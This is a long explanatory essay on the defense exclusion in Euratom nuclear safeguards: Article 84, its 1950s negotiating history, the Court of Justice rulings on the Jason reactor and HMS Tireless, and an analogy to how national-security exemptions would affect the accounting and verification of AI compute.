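# Defense exemptions in Euratom safeguards and in the accounting of AI compute

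## What does a safeguards system count, and what is a defense exemption?

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is an organization of European states for the civil use of nuclear energy. Six countries signed its founding treaty in 1957, and the treaty took effect in 1958. Euratom has the same members as the European Union and is run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The treaty created a common nuclear market and made Euratom the legal owner of special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can be used in a reactor or, in the right form, a bomb.

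The treaty also set up safeguards, a system of record-keeping, reporting and inspection that checks whether nuclear material stays in its declared use. Under Article 77 the Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts ores, source materials (natural and depleted uranium, and thorium) or special fissile materials from the uses their holders have declared. This requirement does not rank one purpose above another. An operator who declares that a batch will become reactor fuel meets it by making reactor fuel from the batch.

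The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, also inspects the same plants. It applies safeguards worldwide, and in most countries it has the narrower task of checking whether anyone has taken material out of peaceful activities for nuclear weapons or for unknown purposes.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), an operator must describe a new plant to the Commission at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives, keep records of every batch, and report each month's stock changes within 15 days of the month's end. Inspectors check that the operator's accounting system works, compare the accounts with the supporting documents, and verify the physical stock, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet*, which dates from Britain's time as a member. When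 the current rules appeared, European Commission (2025) described the duty behind them as preventing the diversion of "civil nuclear materials". The word "civil" does not appear in Article 77, and the limit comes from Article 84, which keeps material meant for defense outside the system.

### One plant's books

Material accountancy resembles the stock-keeping of a warehouse, except that much of the stock is powder, liquid or gas. Take an invented plant that turns plutonium powder into reactor fuel. For accounting purposes it forms one material balance area, a space for which the operator can measure every transfer in and out and, when necessary, everything inside. Over one year its books look like this:

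| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening physical inventory | 100 |
| Receipts | + 500 |
| Shipments | − 480 |
| Book inventory at year's end | 120 |
| Physical inventory at year's end | 118 |
| Material unaccounted for | 2 |

The book inventory is the amount of material the records imply should be there, which is the last physical count plus everything that came in, minus everything that went out. The physical inventory is what the staff find when they weigh, sample and count. Material unaccounted for is the difference between the two. The IAEA subtracts the physical figure from the book figure, so a shortfall is positive. The Commission's regulation names the two in the opposite order, so a shortfall in Euratom's figures can carry a minus sign.

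Whether two missing kilograms of plutonium are cause for alarm depends on how precisely the plant can measure. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) gives the uncertainty to expect when different kinds of plant close their material balance. For plutonium fuel fabrication, the standard deviation is 0.5 percent, which is 2.5 kilograms for the 500 kilograms that came through the plant. A gap of 2 kilograms is within one standard deviation, so it could arise without any theft. Some of the material may be in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure.

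The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. In the small plant, a gap of 8 kilograms would be more than three standard deviations and would need explaining. A plant with ten times the throughput and the same 0.5 percent uncertainty would have a standard deviation of 25 kilograms, so a gap of 8 kilograms could not be distinguished from measurement error. The IAEA lists "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) among the ways to conceal a theft. Inspectors therefore supplement the accounting with seals and cameras, and the agency ties the size of a balance area to how accurately an operator can close the balance.

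Where the material comes in countable pieces, such as the separate, identifiable fuel assemblies in most reactors, the IAEA instead expects the gap to be exactly zero. Any other result points to a mistake or a loss.

Suppose that 30 of the 480 kilograms in the shipments column went to a military plant that no inspector may enter. The gap is still 2 kilograms. IAEA bookkeeping has an entry for this case, a shipment to a "non-safeguarded (non-peaceful) activity". If the military plant later returns 25 kilograms, the civil plant enters them as a receipt and its books still balance. The other 5 kilograms may be in a warhead, in a waste drum or lost, and the civil accounts don't show which. A defense exclusion is the rule that takes material or installations assigned to defense out of Euratom safeguards, and the remaining accounts can balance even when it applies.

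### France, Germany and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Whether a plant may make such a shipment depends on the country it is in. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition, and all other members are non-nuclear-weapon states.

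Non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others get them, and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The cut-off date allowed the treaty to cap the number of weapon states without first disarming the existing ones. It also left those five with military nuclear programs that the treaty does not require them to open to inspectors.

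France is one of the five nuclear-weapon states, so it can lawfully make weapons material and leave it out of the safeguards accounts. Germany has renounced nuclear weapons, and so has given up the main activity that such an exemption would cover. The IAEA's objectives in the two countries therefore differ. In Germany, as in the other non-nuclear-weapon members of Euratom, it tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. In France, its only objective is to detect whether material has been withdrawn from facilities under IAEA safeguards in ways the agreement does not allow. France lists the eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to safeguard. No treaty required France or the other four to offer facilities for safeguards. They did so partly to answer a complaint that safeguards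 would put the nuclear industries of non-weapon states at a commercial disadvantage.

In its annual findings for 2024, the IAEA limited its conclusion for the five weapon states to "nuclear material in selected facilities". For a non-nuclear-weapon state that has also accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider information and access, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities.

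The one exception to this contrast is that a non-nuclear-weapon state may take material out of IAEA safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as powering a submarine. The state must first make an arrangement with the agency, which reports it to its governing board, and the exemption lasts only while the material is in that use. Germany could in principle ask for this exemption, but not for one covering weapons.

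Euratom's inspectors, unlike the IAEA's, have the same basic duty toward civil material in both countries. The 2025 regulation names France as the only "nuclear-weapon Member State"; Britain was also one until it left Euratom in 2020. The regulation sets special procedures for France because some French installations, or parts of them, and some materials may be involved in the production cycle for defense.

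### Chips, clusters and what there is to count

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is the arithmetic neural networks use. Developers link thousands of these chips by fast connections into a cluster in a data center. They use the cluster to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and then to run the model for users. "Compute" means both the chips' processing capacity and the operations they carry out, and any accounting system has to distinguish the two.

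Capacity is a stock, usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit is rough because it leaves out differences in memory and in the connections between chips, but it lets an accountant add up different kinds of hardware.

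Use is the amount of computation the stock performs over time, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If it runs for 30 days at 40 percent of that peak, which allows for the time chips spend waiting for data, it performs about 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 5,000 reaches the same total in 60 days. If the 10,000 chips sat idle for the month, they would perform none, but a register of capacity would list them just the same.

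People who want governments to be able to check each other's promises about AI argue for counting both chips and their use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of large clusters are what their operators claim, and rule out undeclared uses at both known and hidden data centers. A register of chips helps with hidden sites, because chips that were bought but can't be located may be there. It doesn't show what a known cluster did last month, so the verifier also needs an account of operations. If the verifier had only that account, an operator could report one data center accurately and run another in secret. According to the paper, the technical tools for checking use still need much research. There is not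 yet a regional compute regime, in which a body such as the EU would keep and check accounts of its members' chips.

The nuclear vocabulary fits chips better than it fits operations. Chips are items, like fuel assemblies, so last year's count plus deliveries minus disposals should exactly equal this year's. An account of operations is closer to the powder plant's, because a verifier would compare the declared work with an estimate drawn from, say, electricity use, and estimates have errors. Staff who doubt a plutonium balance can weigh the stock again, but operations leave no stock, so a training run cannot be recounted if nobody logged it or kept its results.

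### Four ways to draw an exemption

A national-security exemption is a clause that frees military, defense or intelligence activity from a rule on AI or computing. It would affect a compute account the way the military plant affected the books described above. How much it removes from the account depends on how the drafters define its scope, which they can do by item, site, purpose or owner.

| Exemption | What leaves the accounts | Nuclear illustration | Compute illustration |
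|---|---|---|---|
| By item | Particular, identifiable things | Gram quantities of fissionable material in an instrument's sensor | Chips on a list of serial numbers |
| By site | Everything inside a boundary | A weapons plant | A military data center |
| By purpose | Whatever serves a stated use, while it does so | Uranium in a submarine's reactor | An intelligence agency's training run on a commercial cloud |
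| By owner | Everything a stated holder has, wherever it is | A defense ministry's stock in a civil store | An army's own servers in a shared data center |

Site and item exemptions differ in what an inspector must see to enforce them. For a site exemption, the inspector only needs to watch the gate and record what passes through, so the secrets inside stay protected. An item exemption works as long as the exempt items can still be identified. Under IAEA rules, exempted material must come back under safeguards before anyone stores or processes it together with safeguarded material, because nobody can tell the two apart after mixing.

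Purpose is harder to police because the holder often wants to hide the use. The submarine rule addresses this by requiring the state to give assurances and to agree with the IAEA, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances of the exemption. Fuel in a reactor core also changes purpose slowly, whereas a chip can switch from a bank's work to an air force's between one job and the next. An exemption based on ownership may be the easiest to stretch, despite looking the simplest, because a contract can transfer ownership of a whole cluster overnight without changing the work its machines do.

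Real rules combine these types. The French provisions in the 2025 regulation refer to installations, parts of installations and materials, all identified by their purpose, the production cycle for defense. Combining types is hard to avoid at a mixed installation, a plant or data center that handles civil and defense work at different times or at once.

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a state's declaration (what it lists is true) and its completeness (it omits nothing it should contain). The agency began to press for completeness in the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in states whose declared plants were already under safeguards. Any defense exemption, whether for nuclear material or for compute, deliberately gives up some completeness, which raises the question of what accounts can prove when they leave out one class of holder.

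## What does the Euratom Treaty leave out, and why?

The Euratom Treaty excludes material from safeguards at only two stages. No clause exempts a class of holder, such as armies, defense ministries or weapons plants. The whole exclusion is in the last sentence of Article 84, in the treaty's chapter on safeguards.

### Article 84, clause by clause

The first paragraph of Article 84 in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) provides that "no discrimination shall be made on grounds of the use" intended for ores, source materials or special fissile materials. The Commission therefore can't be more lenient or stricter with the holder of a batch because the material is going to the army. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, relies on this paragraph in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114*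 (2026) when she concludes that the treaty isn't a classical non-proliferation instrument.

The middle paragraph limits the inspectors' powers to the objectives of the safeguards chapter. An inspector who learns that a plant works for the navy may check the plant's books, but has no mandate to object to that work.

The last paragraph excludes materials "intended to meet defence requirements" from safeguards if they are "in the course of being specially processed for this purpose" or if, after that processing, they are, "in accordance with an operational plan, placed or stored in a military establishment".

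Intention alone therefore takes nothing out of the accounts. Suppose a member state separates 200 kilograms of plutonium from spent fuel in a year and reserves 60 of them for warheads. That decision changes nothing for the Commission, which goes on accounting for all 200. The 60 kilograms drop out when someone starts work on them that serves defense in particular, such as shaping the metal into bomb parts. At other stages the wording gives these results:

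| Where the reserved plutonium is | Does Article 84 exclude it? |
|---|---|
| In a civil store, unprocessed | No |
| On a military base, still unprocessed | No, because the storage clause covers only processed material |
| In a workshop that is shaping it into warhead parts | Yes |
| In finished parts, on the road to a base | No, on a literal reading |
| In finished parts, at a base under an operational plan | Yes |
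| Back from a dismantled warhead, reassigned to reactor fuel | No, because it no longer meets a defense need |

The drafters can hardly have wanted inspectors to count bomb parts in transit, and an early official reading of the treaty closes that gap. In *Avis 877*, General Béthouart (1957) reported on the treaty for the defense committee of the Council of the Republic, then the upper house of the French parliament. He said that secrecy toward the other members would begin when the material began to be shaped, and that all control would stop at the gate of the arsenal. He accepted that France's partners would still learn how much fissile material went to defense, and could estimate from that roughly how many weapons France had. In the invented example of 60 kilograms, they would estimate about seven weapons, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per explosive. Béthouart advised against making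 too much of this, since intelligence services can usually estimate the stock of a country with few production sites.

The treaty doesn't define "specially processed". English was not one of the treaty's original languages, and the English phrase is looser than the French *façonnage spécial*, which suggests shaping, a late step in making a weapon. "Processing" could also include the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel.

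It is similarly doubtful that the treaty exempts military enrichment plants. Béthouart explained that weapons needed uranium enriched to 90 percent, which only a special plant could produce, and that such a plant would fall outside Euratom if the French defense services built and ran it. But Article 84 excludes materials, not plants, and Article 78 requires anyone who sets up an installation for separating fissile materials to declare its basic technical characteristics. His conclusion therefore goes further than the text. The EU's Court of Justice also went further than the text in 2005, when it ruled in a case about Jason, a British naval training reactor, that the treaty does not cover military uses at all.

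"Defence requirements" covers more than weapons, since the fuel for a submarine's reactor also serves defense. Article 84 does not mention nuclear-weapon states, a category that the Non-Proliferation Treaty created eleven years later. On its wording alone, fuel for a German submarine would leave Euratom safeguards during fabrication, just as fuel for a French one would. Mildenstein writes that military material in nuclear-weapon states is exempt while all nuclear material in the other members stays under Euratom safeguards, which may describe the combined effect of several treaties. Germany's promises not to make weapons are in other agreements.

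### Use as declared

Even without the defense exclusion, Euratom's inspectors would not be responsible for preventing military use. Under Article 77(a), they check only whether material is used "as declared by the users".

The sociologist Grégoire Mallard (2010), in *Crafting the Nuclear World Order (1950-1975)*, drew on the secret record of the negotiations and describes this test as a "control of conformity". American inspectors, and the IAEA's after them, exercised a "control of finality", meaning that they had to verify that the end use was not military. The two tests can give opposite verdicts on the same facts:

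| Declared use | Actual use | Use as declared | Ban on weapons use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Reactor fuel | Met | Met |
| Reactor fuel | Warhead | Broken | Broken |
| Warhead | Warhead | Met | Broken |
| Warhead | Reactor fuel | Broken | Met |

A member state may therefore declare a defense use, carry it out and comply fully with Article 77(a). Mallard found no limit in the treaty on members' military uses of nuclear energy. But inspectors can't confirm that the state kept to its declaration, because under Article 84 they lose access once special processing begins. They can establish that the plutonium reached the workshop, but not that it was made into a warhead.

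Article 77 covers plutonium that a government has reserved for warheads but not yet processed, although this plutonium is not civil in any ordinary sense. Summaries of Article 77 as a rule about "civil" materials, such as the one in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023), leave this case out.

Users who break the safeguards rules face sanctions under Article 83, which range from a warning to the withdrawal of their material. Mildenstein lists eight such decisions between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, and in the eighth the Commission placed a German company, ANF, under outside administration.

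Article 77(b) can still impose a ban on weapons use, because it also requires the Commission to ensure compliance with safeguards promises that Euratom has made to other countries. The United States, the largest supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s, required that its exports serve only civilian purposes and remain traceable. According to Mildenstein, the founders included safeguards primarily to make those imports possible. Someone who put material covered by such a promise into a warhead would breach Article 77(b), even if they openly declared the warhead.

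Mallard argues that the United States nevertheless lost its "right of pursuit" after its 1958 agreement with Euratom, so fuel it sold to West Germany for peaceful purposes could pass to France and end up in French warheads. Whether that was a real gap depends more on the supply agreement than on Article 84. If Euratom itself has promised peaceful use, it is still bound by that promise when the material moves from one member state to another.

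Béthouart had already applied the same logic to supply. Under Article 52, Euratom's supply agency may not discriminate between users according to their intended use unless that use is illicit. He argued that no Euratom body, including the agency, decides what is illicit, because that depends on the commitments each state has made. France had not renounced nuclear weapons, so every use was lawful for France.

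### Who owns the plutonium

Euratom's ownership of special fissile materials does not rule out national weapons, because Article 86 of the consolidated treaty limits that ownership to materials "subject to the safeguards". The Community's ownership therefore ends where safeguards end. Article 91 of the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom)* (1957) leaves the ownership of everything else to national law. When the 60 kilograms in the earlier example moved from the store to the workshop, they would pass from the Community to whichever owner national law named, without any sale.

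Community ownership of nuclear material can't limit the defense exclusion, because the exclusion determines which material the Community owns. Even for material under safeguards, ownership gives the Community little day-to-day control. Article 87 gives holders an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to their obligations under the treaty, and Béthouart cited this as evidence that military use was lawful. Mallard describes a special kind of property in which the Community can't exercise ordinary ownership rights, such as selling or storing the material, unless Euratom's inspectors prove that the holder has done something illicit. Ownership still has some legal weight, since the Court of Justice reasoned in a 1978 ruling, cited by Mildenstein, that any loss or misuse of the materials concerns the Community because the Community owns them.

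Ownership of fissile materials had little effect on weapons, but it took up much of the negotiators' time. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, an account from a Luxembourg research archive on European integration, France and West Germany disputed it until January 1957. The six governments settled the question at a conference in Paris on 19 and 20 February 1957, agreeing that Euratom would own only "special" fissile materials. Natural uranium therefore comes under safeguards but belongs to its holder.

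### From the European Defence Community to Rome

In 1952, five years before Euratom, the same six countries signed a much stricter treaty. The European Defence Community treaty would have merged their armed forces and forbidden them to produce war materials without a permit from the community's executive. An annex counted any nuclear fuel that a state produced beyond 500 grams a year as weapons material, regardless of its intended use. At that rate, a country would need 16 years to accumulate the 8 kilograms that the IAEA now associates with one explosive. In "strategically exposed" areas, which in practice meant West Germany, a permit for atomic weapons also required a unanimous vote of the governments.

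The 1952 treaty thus treated the quantity as evidence of a military purpose, whereas under Euratom the holder states the purpose. The French National Assembly rejected the defense community in August 1954. That October, West Germany agreed in the Paris accords, which brought it into the western alliance, not to make nuclear weapons, but France made no such promise.

The French government was unenthusiastic when the talks that led to Euratom began. The historian Frances Lynch notes that in April 1955 it supported neither a common market nor the alternative that Jean Monnet favored, a plan for energy, transport and atomic energy. Monnet, a French official who had just stepped down as head of the European Coal and Steel Community, set up a pressure group, the Action Committee for the United States of Europe. In January 1956 the committee called for a community that would own all fissile materials,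 use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and give its members equal rights. Guy Mollet, the incoming French prime minister, endorsed the plan on 31 January and renounced a French bomb.

The renunciation did not last. The heads of France's Atomic Energy Commission feared having to share their advances with countries that had done less, and its chief administrator, Pierre Guillaumat, wanted the military program to come first. According to Étienne Deschamps in *Euratom and France's military plans*, they warmed to Euratom because France could spend more of its own money on weapons if the six countries shared the cost of civil nuclear power, including an enrichment plant.

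In July 1956, members of the French National Assembly who favored a bomb won a concession during a debate on Euratom. According to CVCE, the treaty would use a legal device to leave member states free to act in the military field, except for those that had to renounce nuclear weapons because of the war. Prime Minister Guy Mollet had also changed his position. He told the French negotiators that Euratom "will not be an obstacle" to a French decision to build nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Wilson Center's notes to *Revision of the EURATOM Treaty*, a 1960 letter from French foreign minister Couve de Murville.

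West Germany objected that these demands violated equality between members. According to Deschamps, the West Germans feared that France would use military secrecy as an excuse to escape the supervision its partners had to accept, while those partners indirectly helped French weapons research. As a compromise, Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who chaired the talks, proposed that members put off making nuclear weapons for several years. French leaders interpreted the offer very narrowly and repeated that the Assembly would never ratify a treaty that gave up the bomb.

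The Suez crisis in autumn 1956 hardened their position. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, wanted the common market, which the six were negotiating alongside Euratom. In January 1957 he accepted that Euratom would not supervise installations used for a member's national defense.

The concession Deschamps reports was about facilities, but Article 84 is about materials. France's late change of course may explain some of that mismatch. Béthouart complained that the text was a little unclear because the government had started from a different position. His committee had disliked the idea of a treaty banning military use, and it judged this one by whether France would have the legal right to make weapons, enough fissile material to make them, and secrecy while doing so. Maurice Faure, a junior foreign minister, had assured the committee in February 1957 that national needs would always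 have first claim on the fissile material France produced. The committee recommended ratification on that understanding.

The final text treats the members as equals, because any of them may invoke Article 84. But in 1954 West Germany had given up its main reason to do so. Article 85 also made the bargain hard to renegotiate, since even the procedures for applying safeguards can change only by a unanimous vote of the Council.

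### A French bomb or a European one

Historians agree that France fought for the exclusion and got it, but not on what the treaty was meant to achieve. Mildenstein, following earlier legal scholarship, describes Euratom safeguards partly as a way to keep West Germany from developing nuclear weapons. Some international relations scholars go further, counting Euratom among the early steps toward the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and see it as also aimed at France.

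Mallard rejects this. He argues that the treaty's authors wanted to help a united Europe acquire nuclear weapons, and that the treaty looked like a barrier to proliferation because they had presented it that way in Washington. Monnet's emissaries told the Americans in February 1957 that Euratom would buy six American power plants and the fuel to run them. Six years after the treaty was signed, Euratom had bought one. The emissaries also neglected to tell American senators that Euratom's controls checked only whether nuclear material was used as declared.

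Mallard's main evidence is a set of secret agreements that became known when archives opened in the 1990s. He dates a treaty of military cooperation between France and West Germany to February 1957, and its extension to Italy to that November. In 1958 France opened its production of enriched uranium to both partners. The French historian Georges-Henri Soutou, on whom Mallard draws, concluded that the three countries meant to make jointly owned warheads. Mallard contrasts his account with those of Andrew Moravcsik and Alan Milward, who explain European integration mainly by the economic interests of states.

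The secret agreements make it hard to argue that everyone who negotiated Euratom wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they are weaker evidence about Article 84 itself. France's National Defence Committee had ruled out a European nuclear force in the spring of 1955, as Deschamps notes, and the demand for an exclusion came from French politicians who wanted a national weapon. In July 1957, Béthouart discussed whether France's partners would be able to count French weapons, an odd worry if the weapons were to be joint, though he may not have known of the secret agreements. The Franco-German agreement came within weeks of Adenauer's concession, so the two may have been linked, but the French had been demanding a free hand since the previous year. Charles de Gaulle ended the joint project soon after he returned to power in 1958, and the exclusion then served a purely French program.

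Monnet's aims are the hardest to determine. In January 1956 his committee passed a resolution calling for peaceful use only, but Mallard portrays him as concealing a military purpose from the American Congress a year later. He may have had that purpose all along, or he may have accepted it once France would not sign a treaty without it. We can't tell which from what his emissaries said in 1957.

The Soviet government distrusted Euratom from the start. *EURATOM, the Soviet Union and Military Nuclear Programmes* (Howlett, 1990) quotes the view that Moscow saw it as a way to give West Germany the technology for a bomb. The French foreign ministry, by contrast, came to value Euratom as a check on West German nuclear weapons. In March 1960, a month after France's first nuclear test, Couve de Murville warned the prime minister against a treaty revision that would lift Euratom's controls on uranium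 and thorium. Without them, he wrote, France would have to either give up enforcing West Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons or accept equivalent controls under the Western European Union, a defense alliance that included Britain. Those controls would interfere with France's own weapons program, which Article 84 exempted from Euratom's controls.

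## Who decides what counts as defense?

Article 84 sets two stages at which defense material leaves the safeguards accounts, but the treaty's drafters did not specify who decides what counts as defense. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had no clear occasion to answer that question for more than forty years, although France tested nuclear weapons for most of that time. It eventually had to answer in a case about waste from a small teaching reactor in London.

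### The reactor at Greenwich

Jason was a 10-kilowatt reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. A large power reactor produces roughly 300,000 times as much heat. Britain's Ministry of Defence ran Jason from 1962 to 1996 to train personnel and support research on submarine propulsion.

Dismantling the Jason reactor left radioactive waste. Under Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty, a member state must give the Commission general data on any plan to dispose of such waste, so that the Commission can judge whether the plan could contaminate the water, soil or airspace of another member state. Britain told the Commission about the dismantling. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Britain then refused requests for the data, arguing that the duty did not cover military reactors.

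The Commission had reasons to fight over such a small reactor. In March 2001 the English High Court heard campaigners' challenge to the waste permits for the two sites where Britain makes and maintains its Trident warheads. They relied on a Euratom directive that requires a state to justify in advance any activity that exposes people to radiation. According to Estates Gazette's *R v The Environment Agency, ex parte Marchiori and another*, a law report, the High Court held that Euratom regulates only civilian uses, so the directive did not apply to the sites. The Commission rejected that reading in September. In December the British government told Parliament that it noted the Commission's views but kept its own, according to Hansard (2001), the parliamentary record. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in *R (Marchiori) v. Environment Agency* (2002).

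The Commission opened a second dispute in October 2003, when it took Britain to the Court of Justice over waste from submarine refits at Devonport, according to Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice for failing to apply* (2003). It also threatened a case over the warhead sites. A ruling on Jason would decide all of these disputes.

### Commission v United Kingdom

The Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation is an indivisible aim, so Article 37 had to cover every source. Contamination crosses a border whether an electricity company or a navy produced it. Earlier case law supported this argument. In 1991 the Court had called for coherent and effective protection against radiation whatever its origin. In 2002, in a dispute over the Convention on Nuclear Safety, it refused to draw an "artificial distinction" (as quoted in Nuclear Engineering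 International) between public health and the safety of radiation sources.

Britain replied that the whole treaty covered only civil uses of nuclear energy, and France intervened in support. Their main argument, according to *TJCE*, a commentary by a Spanish professor of international law (Verdú Baeza, 2006), compared the Euratom Treaty with the treaty founding the European Economic Community, which the same six states signed on the same day. The economic treaty included clauses to protect national defense. Britain and France argued that the six states could not have tacitly given up that protection in a field as sensitive as military nuclear energy, so they must have thought military activities lay outside Euratom.

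Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, whose role was to give the judges an independent opinion before they ruled, advised them to find against Britain. He thought Article 37 covered military reactors and that a state could withhold data only where disclosure would compromise essential national security interests. He concluded that Britain had broken its obligations both by restricting the information and by refusing to negotiate with the Commission. Under his test, Britain would have had to explain how disclosing data about the waste from a teaching reactor that had been shut for years could help an enemy.

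The judges usually follow such opinions, but on 12 April 2005 the Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases, rejected this one and dismissed the Commission's action.

According to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the judges began with the treaty's preamble, which refers to the cause of peace, the prosperity of the signatories' peoples and the peaceful development of atomic energy. They took this as proof that the treaty had a non-military character. They then adopted the comparison that Britain and France had drawn. They reasoned that applying Euratom's rules to military installations and research programs could compromise essential defense interests, and that the treaty contained no exceptions through which a state could protect those interests. They inferred that military activities fell outside the treaty altogether.

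The preamble supports this less well than the Court supposed. The signatories also wanted to "eliminate hazards to the life and health of the public" (quoted in Handrlica, 2018, *The Splendid Durability of the Provisional*), and a naval reactor's waste is such a hazard. Their wish to promote peaceful uses does not show what they agreed about the dangers of other uses. Their intentions were not purely peaceful either, since France, West Germany and Italy were arranging military nuclear cooperation in the same year. Those three countries did put their arrangements in separate agreements, which fits the Court's conclusion better than its reasoning.

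A stronger argument comes from the exceptions the treaty lacks. Its investment chapter requires companies to notify the Commission of new projects in certain industries, and the list, which Handrlica reproduces, includes "nuclear reactors of all types and for all purposes". The chapter has no defense exemption, so if those words covered military reactors, the French would have had to notify the Commission of each new reactor for weapons plutonium. The French Assembly had demanded in 1956 that France remain free to develop nuclear weapons, and it would hardly have ratified such a requirement.

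Yet the Court had argued the other way about the economic treaty. In *Kreil* (2000), Germany defended a rule that kept women out of nearly all armed posts in its forces. The Court observed that the treaty allowed exceptions for public security only in specific articles and refused to infer a general exception from them, so the treaty covered everything else. Its reasoning about Jason is compatible with *Kreil* only if the Euratom Treaty contains no specific exception for defense, but it does contain one.

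### What is Article 84 for?

If the treaty never covered military uses, it would not have needed to exempt material "intended to meet defence requirements" from safeguards. The accounts of the judgment by InforMEA and Verdú Baeza record no answer to this objection, but at least three are possible.

The clause may be redundant. France had fought for the concession, and the negotiators may have wanted it stated explicitly. But courts prefer readings that give each clause some effect.

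On another reading, which follows the reasoning in *Kreil*, Article 84 shows that the treaty does cover military activities. The article's first paragraph supports this reading, because its ban on discriminating between materials by intended use would achieve little if materials intended for military use were already outside the treaty.

The judgment is easiest to justify if Article 84 is read as a rule about when inspections end. Nuclear material usually starts out as civil, or as neither civil nor military, and some of it later moves into military use, so the drafters had to specify when inspectors stop tracking it. Article 24 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* does something similar for knowledge, providing for secrecy when disclosing information from the Community's own research program could harm a member's defense interests.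 Both articles deal with things that leave a civil system, so both are compatible with a treaty about civil uses.

This reading justifies the outcome in Jason, but it fits poorly with the Court's broad language, because "activities falling within the military sphere" could begin earlier than "special processing". If the Court's formula also governed safeguards, a defense ministry could argue that plutonium reserved for warheads left the treaty's scope as soon as the ministry took charge of it, before anyone began to shape it. Inspectors would then account for only 140 of the 200 kilograms in the earlier example, where 60 were reserved.

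The Commission has not drawn that conclusion. Its safeguards regulation of February 2005, reproduced by Eurlexa, already provided for the special procedures that now apply to France, and also applied them to Britain. Excluding the partly military installations would have been simpler. The Commission left the regulation in place after the Jason judgment two months later, and kept the same approach in 2025. The accounts therefore still seem to follow the distinction in Article 84.

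Older case law did not settle the matter. In Ruling 1/78 the Court considered a draft convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, and held that the member states could not join it without the Community. In *Marchiori*, the English High Court later relied on that ruling as showing that Euratom was really concerned with a nuclear common market that had nothing to do with military uses. But the draft convention covered materials for peaceful purposes, as a British minister told Parliament a month after the ruling, according to Hansard (1978). The Court did not need to decide whether the treaty also covered military material, so the ruling can't show that the treaty excluded it.

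### A submarine at Gibraltar

The Commission had one more case pending, which involved lesser secrets and more risk to the public. In May 2000 the British nuclear-powered submarine HMS *Tireless* docked at Gibraltar with a cracked weld in its reactor's cooling circuit and stayed for a year. Verdú Baeza recounts that the navy classed the port as fit for nuclear repairs only after the submarine had arrived. The new classification required a protection zone with a ten-kilometer radius. Most of the people in that zone lived in Spain, where the British plans did not apply.

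A 1989 Euratom directive requires governments to tell people who could be affected by a radiation emergency, in advance, what protective measures exist and what to do. Britain said that Euratom did not apply and that, in any case, its emergency plan was available in Gibraltar's public library. Verdú Baeza notes that Gibraltar has no institution of that name and that he did not find the plan in either of the two libraries open to the public.

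Geelhoed, again the advocate general, tried to distinguish the case from the Jason judgment. He reasoned that waste data under Article 37 might allow an expert to reverse-engineer a military program. But the directive asked only for general facts about radiation, alarms and first steps in an emergency, and he found no threat to defense in that. Britain could have complied by mailing its plan to the residents. He still advised the Court to dismiss the case, because the judges had excluded military uses from the whole treaty, not just one article.

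The Court agreed in March 2006. The only fact that mattered was that the nuclear energy had a military source, and a directive cannot apply more broadly than the treaty article it is based on. The secrecy of the information and the number of people at risk made no difference.

In both cases, the judges did say that the EU might protect the public from military radiation under its other founding treaty. Verdú Baeza calls this a safety net, but he points out that in 1991 the Court had held that rules against radioactive contamination should be based on the Euratom Treaty, which it had now ruled does not cover military uses.

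Geelhoed and Verdú Baeza both think a small reporting duty survived, under which member states must report the overall level of radioactivity in their air, water and soil. These totals include releases from military sites, since an instrument in a river does not separate naval cesium from civil cesium. An authority can therefore have a complete total without learning how much of it comes from defense.

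### When a state must justify its claim

Elsewhere in EU law, a government that invokes security has to justify the claim. The two main security provisions do not apply to Euratom, so they contrast with the Jason judgment but cannot be used to correct it.

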